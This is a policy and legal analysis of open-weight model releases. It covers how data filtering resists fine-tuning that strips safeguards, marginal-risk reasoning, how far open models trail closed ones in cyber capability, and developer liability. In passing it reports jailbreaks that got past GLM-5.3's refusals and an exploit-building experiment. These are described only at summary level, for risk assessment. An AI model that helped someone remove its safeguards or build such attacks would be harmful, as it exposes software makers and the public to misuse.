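The attack on the largest model took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Unlearning after training added very little. Suppression could become valuable in large models if the trend continues, but Glarou and Jaggi caution that they haven't shown this for bigger models or for truly hazardous subjects.

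Training a model with 1.03 billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes only about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly half a minute on the chip in the earlier example. Every defence failed within the attack budget.

Filtering failed after 100,000 tokens here but held for 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably mainly because the studies used different tests of failure. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer specialist questions. Glarou and Jaggi's results offer some support for this explanation, since the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone, well after they had caught up on PubMed text. Resistance figures from different studies therefore can't be ranked against each other.

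The studies' findings also differ on how model size affects recovery. With document filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's larger models needed slightly less text to recover than the smaller ones. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. Neither result allows a confident prediction about a frontier model hundreds of times larger.

Another approach is modular pretraining, in which the developer trains the model so that a chosen kind of knowledge collects in one part of the weights, then deletes that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this yields two models from one training run, so a developer could offer the complete version to trusted users and publish the other. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale.

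### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering training data works best when a harm depends on specific knowledge found in a small, recognisable set of documents, and the attacker can't easily get that knowledge elsewhere. Much of the worrying knowledge in biology is like this. A novice who wants help with a pathogen can't guess the details of a laboratory method, and may not know which papers to give a filtered model. The filter would be much less of an obstacle to a state weapons programme with its own data and experts.

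Even in biology, filtering makes models less useful to honest users. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, removing medical documents barely changed performance on general questions but clearly weakened it on biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep. A filter for dangerous virology could similarly make a model worse at vaccine research. Users could restore some of the lost ability by giving the model relevant papers, but attackers could do the same.

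Filtering training data seems to do little about general tendencies such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. A model doesn't need rare facts to produce abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data with harmful content filtered out. These models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Some researchers argue that a model must have seen harmful material to recognise and avoid it.

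Removing sexual abuse imagery from the training data is plainly right, and can make the released model less able to produce it. A shortage of training data may protect a filtered biology model, but it doesn't protect an image model from offenders who already have such images and can train add-ons on them.

Cyberattacks are probably the hardest case, because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. A programmer must understand how a flaw could be exploited to fix it, and a company testing its own network uses many of the same techniques as an intruder. Bengio and colleagues add that strong coding ability, which also helps attackers, is highly valuable for legitimate work, so developers have a commercial reason to keep it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit such closely entangled abilities.

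Filtering the training data also can't keep out much of the information a hacker needs, because that information is in the target's own software, which the model can read while it works. gpt-oss failed at hacking challenges mostly because it was a poor agent, and developers are working hard to fix that weakness because it also makes models worse at ordinary programming. The developer of a strong open-weight coding model therefore has no proven way to build in lasting protection against its use in cyberattacks, and has to manage that risk mainly through its decision about release.

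## Measuring added risk against what is already available

A developer that can't build lasting safeguards into a model has to decide whether to publish it anyway. The decision often depends on what the developer compares the model with.

The absolute risk after a release is all the harm to expect once the model is available. The marginal risk is only the part that would not have happened without the release. Write H(S) for the harm to expect in a year when attackers have a set of tools S. Releasing a model m then adds

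marginal risk = H(S + m) − H(S)

Suppose attackers would carry out 40 serious attacks a year with existing tools and 42 if the new model were also available. The absolute risk is 42 attacks and the marginal risk is two. If there would be no attacks without the model and two with it, the marginal risk would also be two. Marginal risk therefore measures how much difference releasing the model makes, but not whether the resulting total is tolerable.

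### Where the idea comes from

Bommasani, Kapoor and others first proposed this comparison in a policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned it into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names the threat and the attacker, estimates the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst then asks how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

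Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this procedure and found six of them incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but didn't call them wrong.

They also assessed two cases themselves. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, but a fine-tuned open model let people without skill make them of a specific person, and good defences were hard to find.

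Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They nevertheless said their method was not a complete framework for release decisions, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness and can't account for risks nobody has thought of.

NTIA used the same idea in its July 2024 report on open weights. The report counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if that risk was greater than the risk from closed weights, from search engines and other technology, and from open models already released. NTIA therefore in effect compared each new model with the most dangerous alternative. It recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them.

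NTIA also admitted that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release. A worst-case fine-tuning test partly solves this problem, but it measures what a model can do, so the developer still has to guess how much harm would follow.

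### How the baseline changes the answer

The added risk from Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, depends on what the model is compared with. It is plainly more dangerous than web search, since it can build working attacks on software by itself. It was also a large step up from earlier open models. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. No open model had done better in Irregular's tests, but the leading closed models had.

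A developer that compared GLM-5.3 with closed models could conclude that it added no new risk and publish it, but the same developer might well hold it back after comparing it with earlier open models. The choice of baseline also mattered for gpt-oss, which after retraining beat human experts on one biology test but only matched other open models.

The most defensible baseline for measuring added risk is whatever the attacker would otherwise use. An intelligence agency may already have better tools, in which case the release gives it little. A criminal who keeps getting blocked by hosted services would probably turn to the best open model already available. A developer therefore needs to make a separate comparison for each kind of attacker it worries about, and should give the most weight to the one the release would help most.

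### When a release adds almost nothing

Suppose a developer's new model, even after worst-case fine-tuning, is no better at any dangerous task than an open model people have been downloading for months. An attacker who can't get the new model will use the old one. Withholding the new model would therefore prevent no harm, and honest users would lose whatever it does better. On this argument, the developer breaches no duty by publishing it. Tse and colleagues agree that the added risk is minimal when a model merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2025 edition of their report, say that considering marginal risk helps keep restrictions proportionate.

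The argument is sound if its premise is true. But a model with the same scores as existing models can still add risk if it is cheaper, runs on a smaller machine or is easier to retrain, so the developer has to check those things too. NTIA also warned that its approach doesn't mean it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist.

The main difficulty is that few releases add exactly nothing, and small additions accumulate. Suppose the risk from open models stands at 100 on some scale, and five developers each release a model that raises it by 5%. Each of them can truthfully say that it added very little. But the total is now

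100 × 1.05⁵ ≈ 128

which is 28% above the start. After 15 such releases it would have more than doubled. Each release becomes part of the next developer's baseline, so a rule that allows any increase of up to 5% sets no limit on the total. Bengio and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" scenario, and say that companies or regulators must first fix a tolerable level of risk against which to judge each addition.

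A small rise in a test score can also mean a much larger rise in risk. If an attack has 20 independent steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 12% of the time. If its success rate at each step rises by 5%, to 94.5%, it completes the whole attack about 32% of the time.

Supporters of the marginal approach can reply that this arithmetic leaves out improvements in defence. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after every release, the total in the example would end at about 99 instead of 128. Bengio and colleagues accept that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve. But in their 2026 report they found little concrete evidence of how well societal resilience measures work against AI risks, so a developer shouldn't assume that defences will keep up.

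A fixed limit also restricts the last developers to publish the most. If the limit in the example were 120, the first three developers could publish, taking the total to about 116. The fourth could not, because its model would take the total to 122, even though it added about as much as each of the others. The fourth developer would have reason to complain, but stopping it would still prevent a real increase. Announcing the limit in advance would be fairer than setting it when the fourth model appeared. Developers could also report two comparisons, one with the best open model available today and one with a reference model from a fixed date, so that readers can see the accumulated change.

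### Open models without safeguards and hosted models with them

A closed model's test score can be a misleading baseline, because an attacker benefits from the model only if the provider's safeguards fail. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks by itself, and gave it only to selected organisations. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found similarly strong abilities in GLM-5.3. But the public couldn't use Mythos Preview, so it would be wrong to count it among the tools criminals already had.

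In simulated tests, the Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. However, Anthropic competes with Z.AI, GLM-5.3's developer, and the tests don't show what a determined attacker could get out of Claude. Even if GLM-5.3 had resisted every attack, people could still have removed its refusals.

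Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed release is safe. A closed model should therefore count in the baseline to the extent that attackers can get dangerous help from it. It should count for little if the provider blocks nearly all attempts to get such help and closes the accounts behind them. A comparable open model adds less risk when the closed one is easy to jailbreak and the provider rarely notices.

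The other common reply is that open release helps defenders. Baptista and Chen of Reuters describe Z.AI's argument that small security teams and open-source software developers should have advanced tools too. Lambert (2026) defends a related view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Some weeks after GLM-5.3's release, he had written that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". By the end of October, after a wave of critical software flaws had come to light, he largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it.

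An experiment published the same day gives some reason for concern. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how they and their colleagues at the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes before they reach users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from those fixes to the flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The computing cost about $1,000. Lambert points out that finding such an attack is only one stage of a crime, since the attacker must also get people to visit the page. The experiment doesn't settle how much damage open models will do, but it makes Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement that these models add little risk in finding software flaws look out of date. They had assumed that defenders would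 keep better tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Even where a closed model is well guarded, an open model with similar abilities may soon follow. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay for cybersecurity abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports its tests of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and defines the lag as the time between their release dates and those of the closed models with the most similar results.

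AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. The easiest needed only a technical background, and the hardest about ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind.

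AISI then ran both models ten times on the simulated company network that it later used for Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months earlier. The overall estimate of GLM-5.2's lag was therefore four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

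AISI regarded the network result as weaker evidence because there were fewer network simulations than short tasks. The networks had no active defenders. A model that stopped partway might have lacked either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI made no special effort to raise the open models' scores, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. The results also provide no evidence about biology.

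The test scores also don't reflect price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could attempt about 45 times as many tasks with the open model, which is an added risk even if the two models are equally skilled.

The American institute, CAISI, reported similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed about as well in cybersecurity as a closed model from February, and about as well overall as one from December 2025.

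Later, in October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an Epoch AI index that combines several cybersecurity tests, though some scores come from only a few of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between the 157 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and the 162 of GPT-5.5 from April. This result and AISI's don't show that the gap has widened, because Epoch AI counted back from October, whereas AISI counted back from the open model's release. Counted AISI's way, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind.

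Months are also an imperfect measure of how far open models trail closed ones, because abilities don't improve at a steady rate. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two new OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers might not get the same results. A six-month lag matters much more just after closed models make a jump like this, and nobody knows whether open models will match it on the usual schedule.

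### If somebody else will release one anyway

A developer may argue that holding a model back is pointless because a rival will soon publish something equivalent. If the rival does so, the first developer has still achieved a delay. The value of that delay is roughly

d × (h − b) + g

where d is its length in months, h is the extra harm the open model would do each month, b is the monthly benefit that honest users would lose, and g is the lasting reduction in harm from anything defenders do in the meantime. A delay of three months could be worthwhile even if b is larger than h, provided that defenders use the time well. But if they do nothing with it, g is zero.

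Defenders can achieve a lot in a few months. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The organisations still had to fix those flaws and get the fixes to users, which takes longer.

AISI's estimate of four to seven months is useful to a company that has the leading closed model and is considering publishing its weights. It is less useful to the developer of the best open model, which needs to know how far behind the next open developer is, and that gap may be much shorter. Moonshot AI and Z.AI launched Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 within a month of each other. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for security testing. Two weeks may be enough to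 finish some tests and warn the makers of vulnerable software, but not for most organisations to improve their defences.

The argument that others will release anyway is weaker when it relies on a forecast. A model that people can already download belongs in the baseline, but a rival's plans may change. If a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival will publish an equivalent model within three months, there is a 30% chance that holding back would gain more than three months. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Three developers might each prefer to wait, but all publish because each expects the others to. A developer could avoid this by announcing that it will wait if its rivals do. In the meantime, it could offer the model as a hosted service so that defenders can use it.

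### Risk zones and the margin of safety

Tse and colleagues try to use both comparison and fixed limits. They sort models into zones, using "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
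| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms reduce it | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted researchers, approved uses or a hosted service |
| Red | Crosses a red line, for example in cyberattacks or biology | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess the model |

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should reach a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because a hosted model's provider can reduce some of the risk through its controls, while an open release makes the model available to every kind of attacker at once. They ask developers to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced actor could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three factors exceeds what society can withstand.

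Tse and colleagues leave this to a developer's overall judgement, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. They also say the threshold depends on how resilient the society receiving the model is. But published weights are available in every country, including those whose hospitals and power companies have weak defences, so a developer that considers only its home country will set the threshold too high.

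They also recommend basing scrutiny on how an open model compares with the closed frontier, with the most intensive checks for models that exceed it and lighter ones for models well below it. This recreates the accumulating-baseline problem, because a model can fall into a lighter category as the frontier advances without becoming less dangerous. GLM-5.3's score of 160 on Epoch AI's index would have put it at the frontier in March, but by October the leading closed models scored 171. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by asking developers to review cumulative trends, and their red lines don't move with the frontier. Where the red lines conflict with the frontier comparison, the red lines should take priority.

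They give no formula for the margin of safety, but a developer could build one from the separate reasons its measurement might be too low. Suppose it won't publish a model that can score above 50 on a test of some dangerous task, and its own model scores 38 after worst-case fine-tuning. It might add 3 points for random error, 5 for an attacker with a larger budget, and 6 for better methods that people invent over the next year:

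38 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 52

The developer should hold the weights back, even though the measured score was 12 points below the limit. If the model were hosted, the developer might reasonably add only the 3 points for random error, because it could block attackers and respond to new methods. The limit of 50 therefore corresponds to a measured score of 47 for hosted use and 36 for open weights, so the threshold for open weights is 11 points lower.

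A developer could estimate the 5 points by retraining the model on several budgets and seeing how quickly the score rises. The 6 points are harder to justify, but the developer could retrain an older open model, such as gpt-oss, with current methods and measure how much its score has risen since its release.

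## What reasonable care requires when a product will be altered

If someone retrains a model and uses it to hurt people, the victims could sue the developer that published its weights, and a developer that didn't test the weights before release may have to defend that choice in court. In the United States, the victims would probably sue for negligence, which means seeking compensation for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Reasonable care is what a prudent person would have done about a foreseeable risk. American courts have applied this standard for decades to machines that buyers altered, but they have not settled how it applies to model weights.

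### Negligence and the price of a precaution

The victim has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the victim harm. The duty is often the easiest of these to prove. Under the state law described in the Minnesota District Court's *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), anyone whose own conduct creates a foreseeable risk of injury must take reasonable care to prevent it.

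Whether the developer breached that duty depends on how much care was reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. In his formula, a person should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about whether this defines negligence, and juries rarely do the arithmetic. But many courts weigh the same things in words. In Minnesota, they balance the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of an effective precaution.

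Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

Suppose a model, if released, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being modified in a way that causes $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so the developer should pay for a $3 million test that would avert it. Withholding the model would also avert the harm, but if that meant forgoing $500 million of benefit, the loss would be 50 times the expected harm. If the chance were 1 in 10, the expected harm would be $1 billion, which would justify the test and, if nothing cheaper worked, withholding the model. The developer should still test first, because the test might show that the model is safe to release, which would preserve the $500 million of benefit.

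A test only averts harm if the developer acts on the result, so its cost includes the lost benefits of the releases it stops. In the 1 in 1,000 case, a perfect test would lead the developer to withhold the model once in a thousand times. That adds $0.5 million on average, for a total of $3.5 million, still well below the $10 million of expected harm the test prevents. An imperfect test may not be worth it, since one that detects only 30% of dangerous models prevents $3 million of expected harm and costs slightly more than that. If the test also wrongly flags 2% of safe models, the lost benefits come to about $10 million, as much as all the harm it could prevent.

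Evidence that a model might be dangerous can therefore justify a duty to test it without justifying a duty to withhold it. With these figures, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster is enough to require a reasonably accurate test, but withholding the model is justified only if the chance exceeds 5%.

The formula is weak because nobody knows the probabilities this precisely. Two careful experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100, which is all that separates the two examples. The result also depends on whose benefits count. The ALI Adviser's abstract of an article by the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan describes negligence as more sensitive than competing rules to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. This helps open-weight developers, because much of the benefit of a free model goes to researchers, hospitals and small companies.

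### Machines that buyers altered

New York's rule favours manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. The manufacturer had known what its customer was doing, but the state's highest court ruled against the worker, both in negligence and in strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Abdus-Salaam (2014), in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, explains that a product must be safe when it leaves the manufacturer, but that the manufacturer isn't responsible if somebody later destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

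Under this rule, a developer that released a model with working refusals would have a good defence if someone deliberately removed them. It would have a weaker defence if the refusals were poorly made, as *Hoover* illustrates. A farmer's post-hole digger had a plastic shield over its rotating shaft. The shield kept hitting the ground until it broke, and he removed it and didn't buy a $40 replacement. A 16-year-old girl helping her stepfather with the borrowed machine then lost her arm in it.

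The jury awarded about $8.8 million and put 67% of the responsibility on the companies that made, distributed and sold the digger, and 30% on the farmer. The court upheld the verdict because the jury could reasonably find that the shield, or a protruding bolt, was badly designed. An engineer for the manufacturer admitted that the shield sometimes touched the ground during field tests, yet the company never tested how much ground contact the shield could withstand. In dissent, Judge Smith objected that the *Robinson* rule would be meaningless if it protected only manufacturers that had not been negligent.

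When a company fine-tunes a model on harmless medical notes and the model's refusals weaken, the case is closer to the farmer's shield than to the gate in *Robinson*. The company isn't trying to get around the refusals, and the developer knows that people fine-tune open models for ordinary work. The developer can also test with little effort whether the refusals survive. If it doesn't test them, a victim could argue that the safeguard was defective from the start.

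New Jersey is less protective of manufacturers. In *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp*, Handler (1984) wrote that a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a substantial alteration if the alteration was foreseeable and the manufacturer could have prevented or reduced it. An employer had rigged a manually operated die-casting machine to run continuously, and it closed on a worker's hand. The original machine had no safety gate or automatic cut-off. An expert testified that both were available when the manufacturer built the machine, at moderate cost and without making it less useful. The state's Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the original design had contributed to the accident.

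Under a New Jersey Courts jury instruction, an alteration can be reasonably foreseeable even if the manufacturer never thought of it. Anyone in the industry can foresee that people will remove a model's refusals, so a case against an open-weight developer under *Soler* would depend mainly on what the developer could have done about it. In biology, a victim could point to data filtering as a precaution the developer could have taken. In cybersecurity, no lasting safeguard exists, so the victim might have to argue that the developer shouldn't have published the weights at all.

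The American Law Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts follow. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) treats misuse and alteration as relevant to whether a design was defective, what caused the harm, and how to divide responsibility. To prove a design defective, a victim normally has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the foreseeable risk. A manufacturer has no duty to guard against conduct that is sufficiently unreasonable, unusual and costly to avoid.

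For an open-weight model, the parties would argue about what counts as an alternative design. The same model trained on filtered data clearly counts. A victim might also propose a hosted version, which would be much better protected against misuse. The developer would reply that this is a different product, since nobody could run it privately or study its weights.

A manufacturer with no duty to prevent an alteration may still have a duty to warn people about it. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, a worker had lost his hand and forearm in a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. The court held that a claim for failure to warn could survive even if *Robinson* barred a claim about the design, because the reasons for not requiring manufacturers to design against later changes are weaker when applied to warnings. According to Pfotenhauer's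 case summary, *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, the jury assigned only 5% of the liability to the manufacturer and 95% to the employer, and put a third of the total responsibility on the worker. If the 5% applies to the remaining two-thirds, the manufacturer's share of the total was slightly over 3%.

A developer's duty to warn would help companies that might weaken a model's refusals by accident. Warning an attacker that the safeguards can be removed would not prevent misuse and could encourage it. A warning might still help potential victims, such as the makers of software that the modified model could break into, if they receive it early enough to act.

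### Pistols that criminals convert to automatic fire

Several American lawsuits against the pistol maker Glock raise a similar problem. Its ordinary pistols fire one shot per trigger pull, but criminals convert them into machine guns with a small part called a switch. New Jersey Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) summarises the state's allegations that a switch costs less than $20, takes minutes to install, and lets the pistol fire up to 1,200 rounds a minute.

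Glock argues that its pistols are safe as sold and that the criminals who convert them are responsible for the harm. An open-weight developer would probably use the same defence. In 2025, judges in Minnesota and New Jersey refused to dismiss the cases against Glock. The Minnesota judge allowed claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among others. The state alleged that Glock had known about switches since the late 1980s, advertised automatic fire as "fun" and kept selling pistols that were easy to convert. At this stage judges assume that the allegations are true, so neither ruling establishes that Glock did anything wrong.

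A federal law protects gun makers like Glock, but not AI developers, from most lawsuits over other people's crimes, so the states had to bring their cases within an exception. According to Beecher Local's *Glock can’t appeal judge’s greenlighting of Chicago’s ‘switches’ suit* (2026), Chicago is suing under an Illinois provision that legislators wrote in 2023 to enable such suits.

The US Supreme Court also limited gun makers' liability in 2025, in a case that Mexico had brought against Smith & Wesson and others. It said that an ordinary merchant doesn't become liable for every criminal misuse of its goods just by knowing that some buyers will misuse them. This reasoning would help an AI developer accused of aiding a crime, but it would help less against a negligence claim, which doesn't require the developer to have wanted the crime to succeed.

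The comparison with pistols fails mainly because Glock may be able to fix the problem. New Jersey alleges that the company has shown in Europe that it can make its pistols harder to convert. The *Ruger RXM Letter* (2025), from the gun-control group Everytown, cites a rival manufacturer's statement that it was changing its design after California banned convertible pistols. A pistol that is harder to convert can still do everything a lawful owner needs, but nobody knows how to make model weights that a hospital can retrain for its own purposes and a weapons programme cannot.

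Fitting a switch also has a single purpose, and civilians generally commit a crime by doing it. Fine-tuning has many lawful purposes, and even removing a model's refusals can be useful for research. The evidence of harm is also much stronger for pistols, because police recover converted ones from suspects. But one difference strengthens the case for expecting care from AI developers. Each converted pistol needs its own switch, whereas one person can modify a model and give copies to anyone.

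Without a feasible redesign, a court could hold the developer liable only by deciding that releasing the weights was careless. According to the *Restatement (Third)*, American courts generally leave it to legislatures and agencies to decide whether dangerous but widely used products should be on sale. Some legislatures have banned the sale of convertible pistols, and gun makers and owners are challenging the bans. A federal judge temporarily blocked Connecticut's ban (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*), and Glock has brought a similar challenge against Maryland (Knighton, 2026, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*).

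### What else the victim has to prove

An open-weight developer would probably argue that a criminal's decision to misuse the model broke the chain of causation. In Minnesota, a later act, even a crime, relieves the original wrongdoer of liability only if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the wrongdoer could not reasonably have foreseen it. The argument would be weak there, since developers know that people remove safeguards and that some of those people are criminals. It would be stronger in New York, where *Robinson* protects a manufacturer from liability for some alterations that it foresaw.

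On how precisely a developer must have foreseen the harm, *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to ask only whether the general class of failure was foreseeable, not the specific failure that occurred. The paper accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but argues that it leaves the harder problem of dividing fault among several parties. Its solution relies mainly on a log of the interaction between the person and the AI system. If an attacker runs a modified model on a private machine, any log belongs to the attacker, who can delete it.

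Missing records could hurt either the developer or the victim. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer blaming a user who jailbroke its model would have to prove who the user was, that the jailbreak happened, and possibly that its safeguards were sufficient. A hosted provider may have records of all this, but an open-weight developer probably won't. The victim, however, must first show that the developer's model was involved, which may be difficult if the attacker used a derivative that combined several models.

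The victim also has to show that the release made a difference. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that attackers would carry out 40 serious attacks a year without a new model and 42 with it. The chance that any particular attack happened because of the release is then

2 ÷ 42 ≈ 5%

In a civil case, the victim normally has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, and general figures like these would fall far short of that standard. Better evidence about a particular attack could change the result, for instance if investigators found that a criminal had failed with every earlier model and succeeded within days of the release. If an equally good model was already available, the developer could argue that the attacker would have used that instead. The victim would reply that the attacker actually used this one, and it isn't clear how courts would resolve the dispute.

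The kind of loss also matters. American negligence law usually compensates strangers for injuries and damaged property, but often not for purely financial losses. A patient harmed when an attack shuts down hospital equipment would have a more conventional claim than a company that loses a week's sales.

Finally, the developer might argue that weights are not a product. The *Restatement (Third)* defines products mainly as tangible goods distributed commercially, but it includes other things when the circumstances are similar enough. Courts have begun to apply product law to software. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court let product-liability and negligence claims about the design of an algorithm go forward. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that no American law gives software general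 immunity from tort claims, though attempts to pass laws specifically on software liability have mostly faltered.

The argument that model weights aren't a product wouldn't defeat an ordinary negligence claim, because negligence covers careless conduct of any kind. A victim could argue that the developer was careless in publishing the weights.

### Whether industry custom sets the standard

Very few developers have reported a worst-case fine-tuning test, so a developer that skipped one could say it did what nearly everyone else does. American courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but usually not as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Only one tug line supplied its boats with radios, but Judge Hand still found that the tugs should have had them, because an entire industry can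 be too slow to adopt an available device. Similarly, under *Soler*, a manufacturer may owe a warning regardless of what is standard in its industry.

A victim could use OpenAI's test of gpt-oss for the same purpose as the example of the one tug line with radios. OpenAI published its method, so a large company would struggle to argue that a test costing perhaps $2 million was out of reach. It could make a better argument that the test's accuracy is unproven. Radio was a proven way to receive forecasts, but nobody knows how often these tests miss a dangerous model or wrongly flag a safe one. Under the Hand formula, those error rates can determine whether a test is worth running.

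A small university group would also have a reasonable defence if its model were much weaker than others already available, because the expected harm would be lower and would justify less care. A smaller budget alone would not be enough. The group might need to run only the cheap version of the test.

Industry custom could matter more if courts treated developers as professionals, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* says they probably will. American courts have traditionally let doctors' own accepted practice largely define the care that doctors owe. An industry that rarely tests for modification would benefit from the same treatment. But the paper describes emerging standards for red-teaming, risk analysis and outside audits, which could become a baseline for other companies.

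Official guidance may influence courts before a custom exists. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that even voluntary government guidance might affect how courts assess reasonable care. A victim's lawyer could quote the UK AI Security Institute's description of adversarial fine-tuning as a crucial step for open-weight releases. Z.AI would be in a particularly awkward position if it released a model without such a test, because it co-wrote a framework that calls the test necessary. The developer's lawyer could reply that NIST's practices are only suggestions.

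### The new European rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability law with stricter rules. As adopted, it gives member states until 9 December 2026 to bring national rules into force, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume defect or causation when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain.

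The directive explicitly treats software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems. A developer might argue that a bare file of weights is only information, since the preamble excludes mere source code. That argument seems weaker for weights that people can run immediately with standard tools.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. A business that suffers a cyberattack would have to rely on other laws.

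Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as a manufacturer. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) accordingly links the removal of safeguards to liability for those who deploy modified models. But if the original developer's model was already defective, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't by itself reduce the developer's liability to the victim. The developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. The victim might respond that weights whose safeguards anyone can remove in minutes were defective when released.

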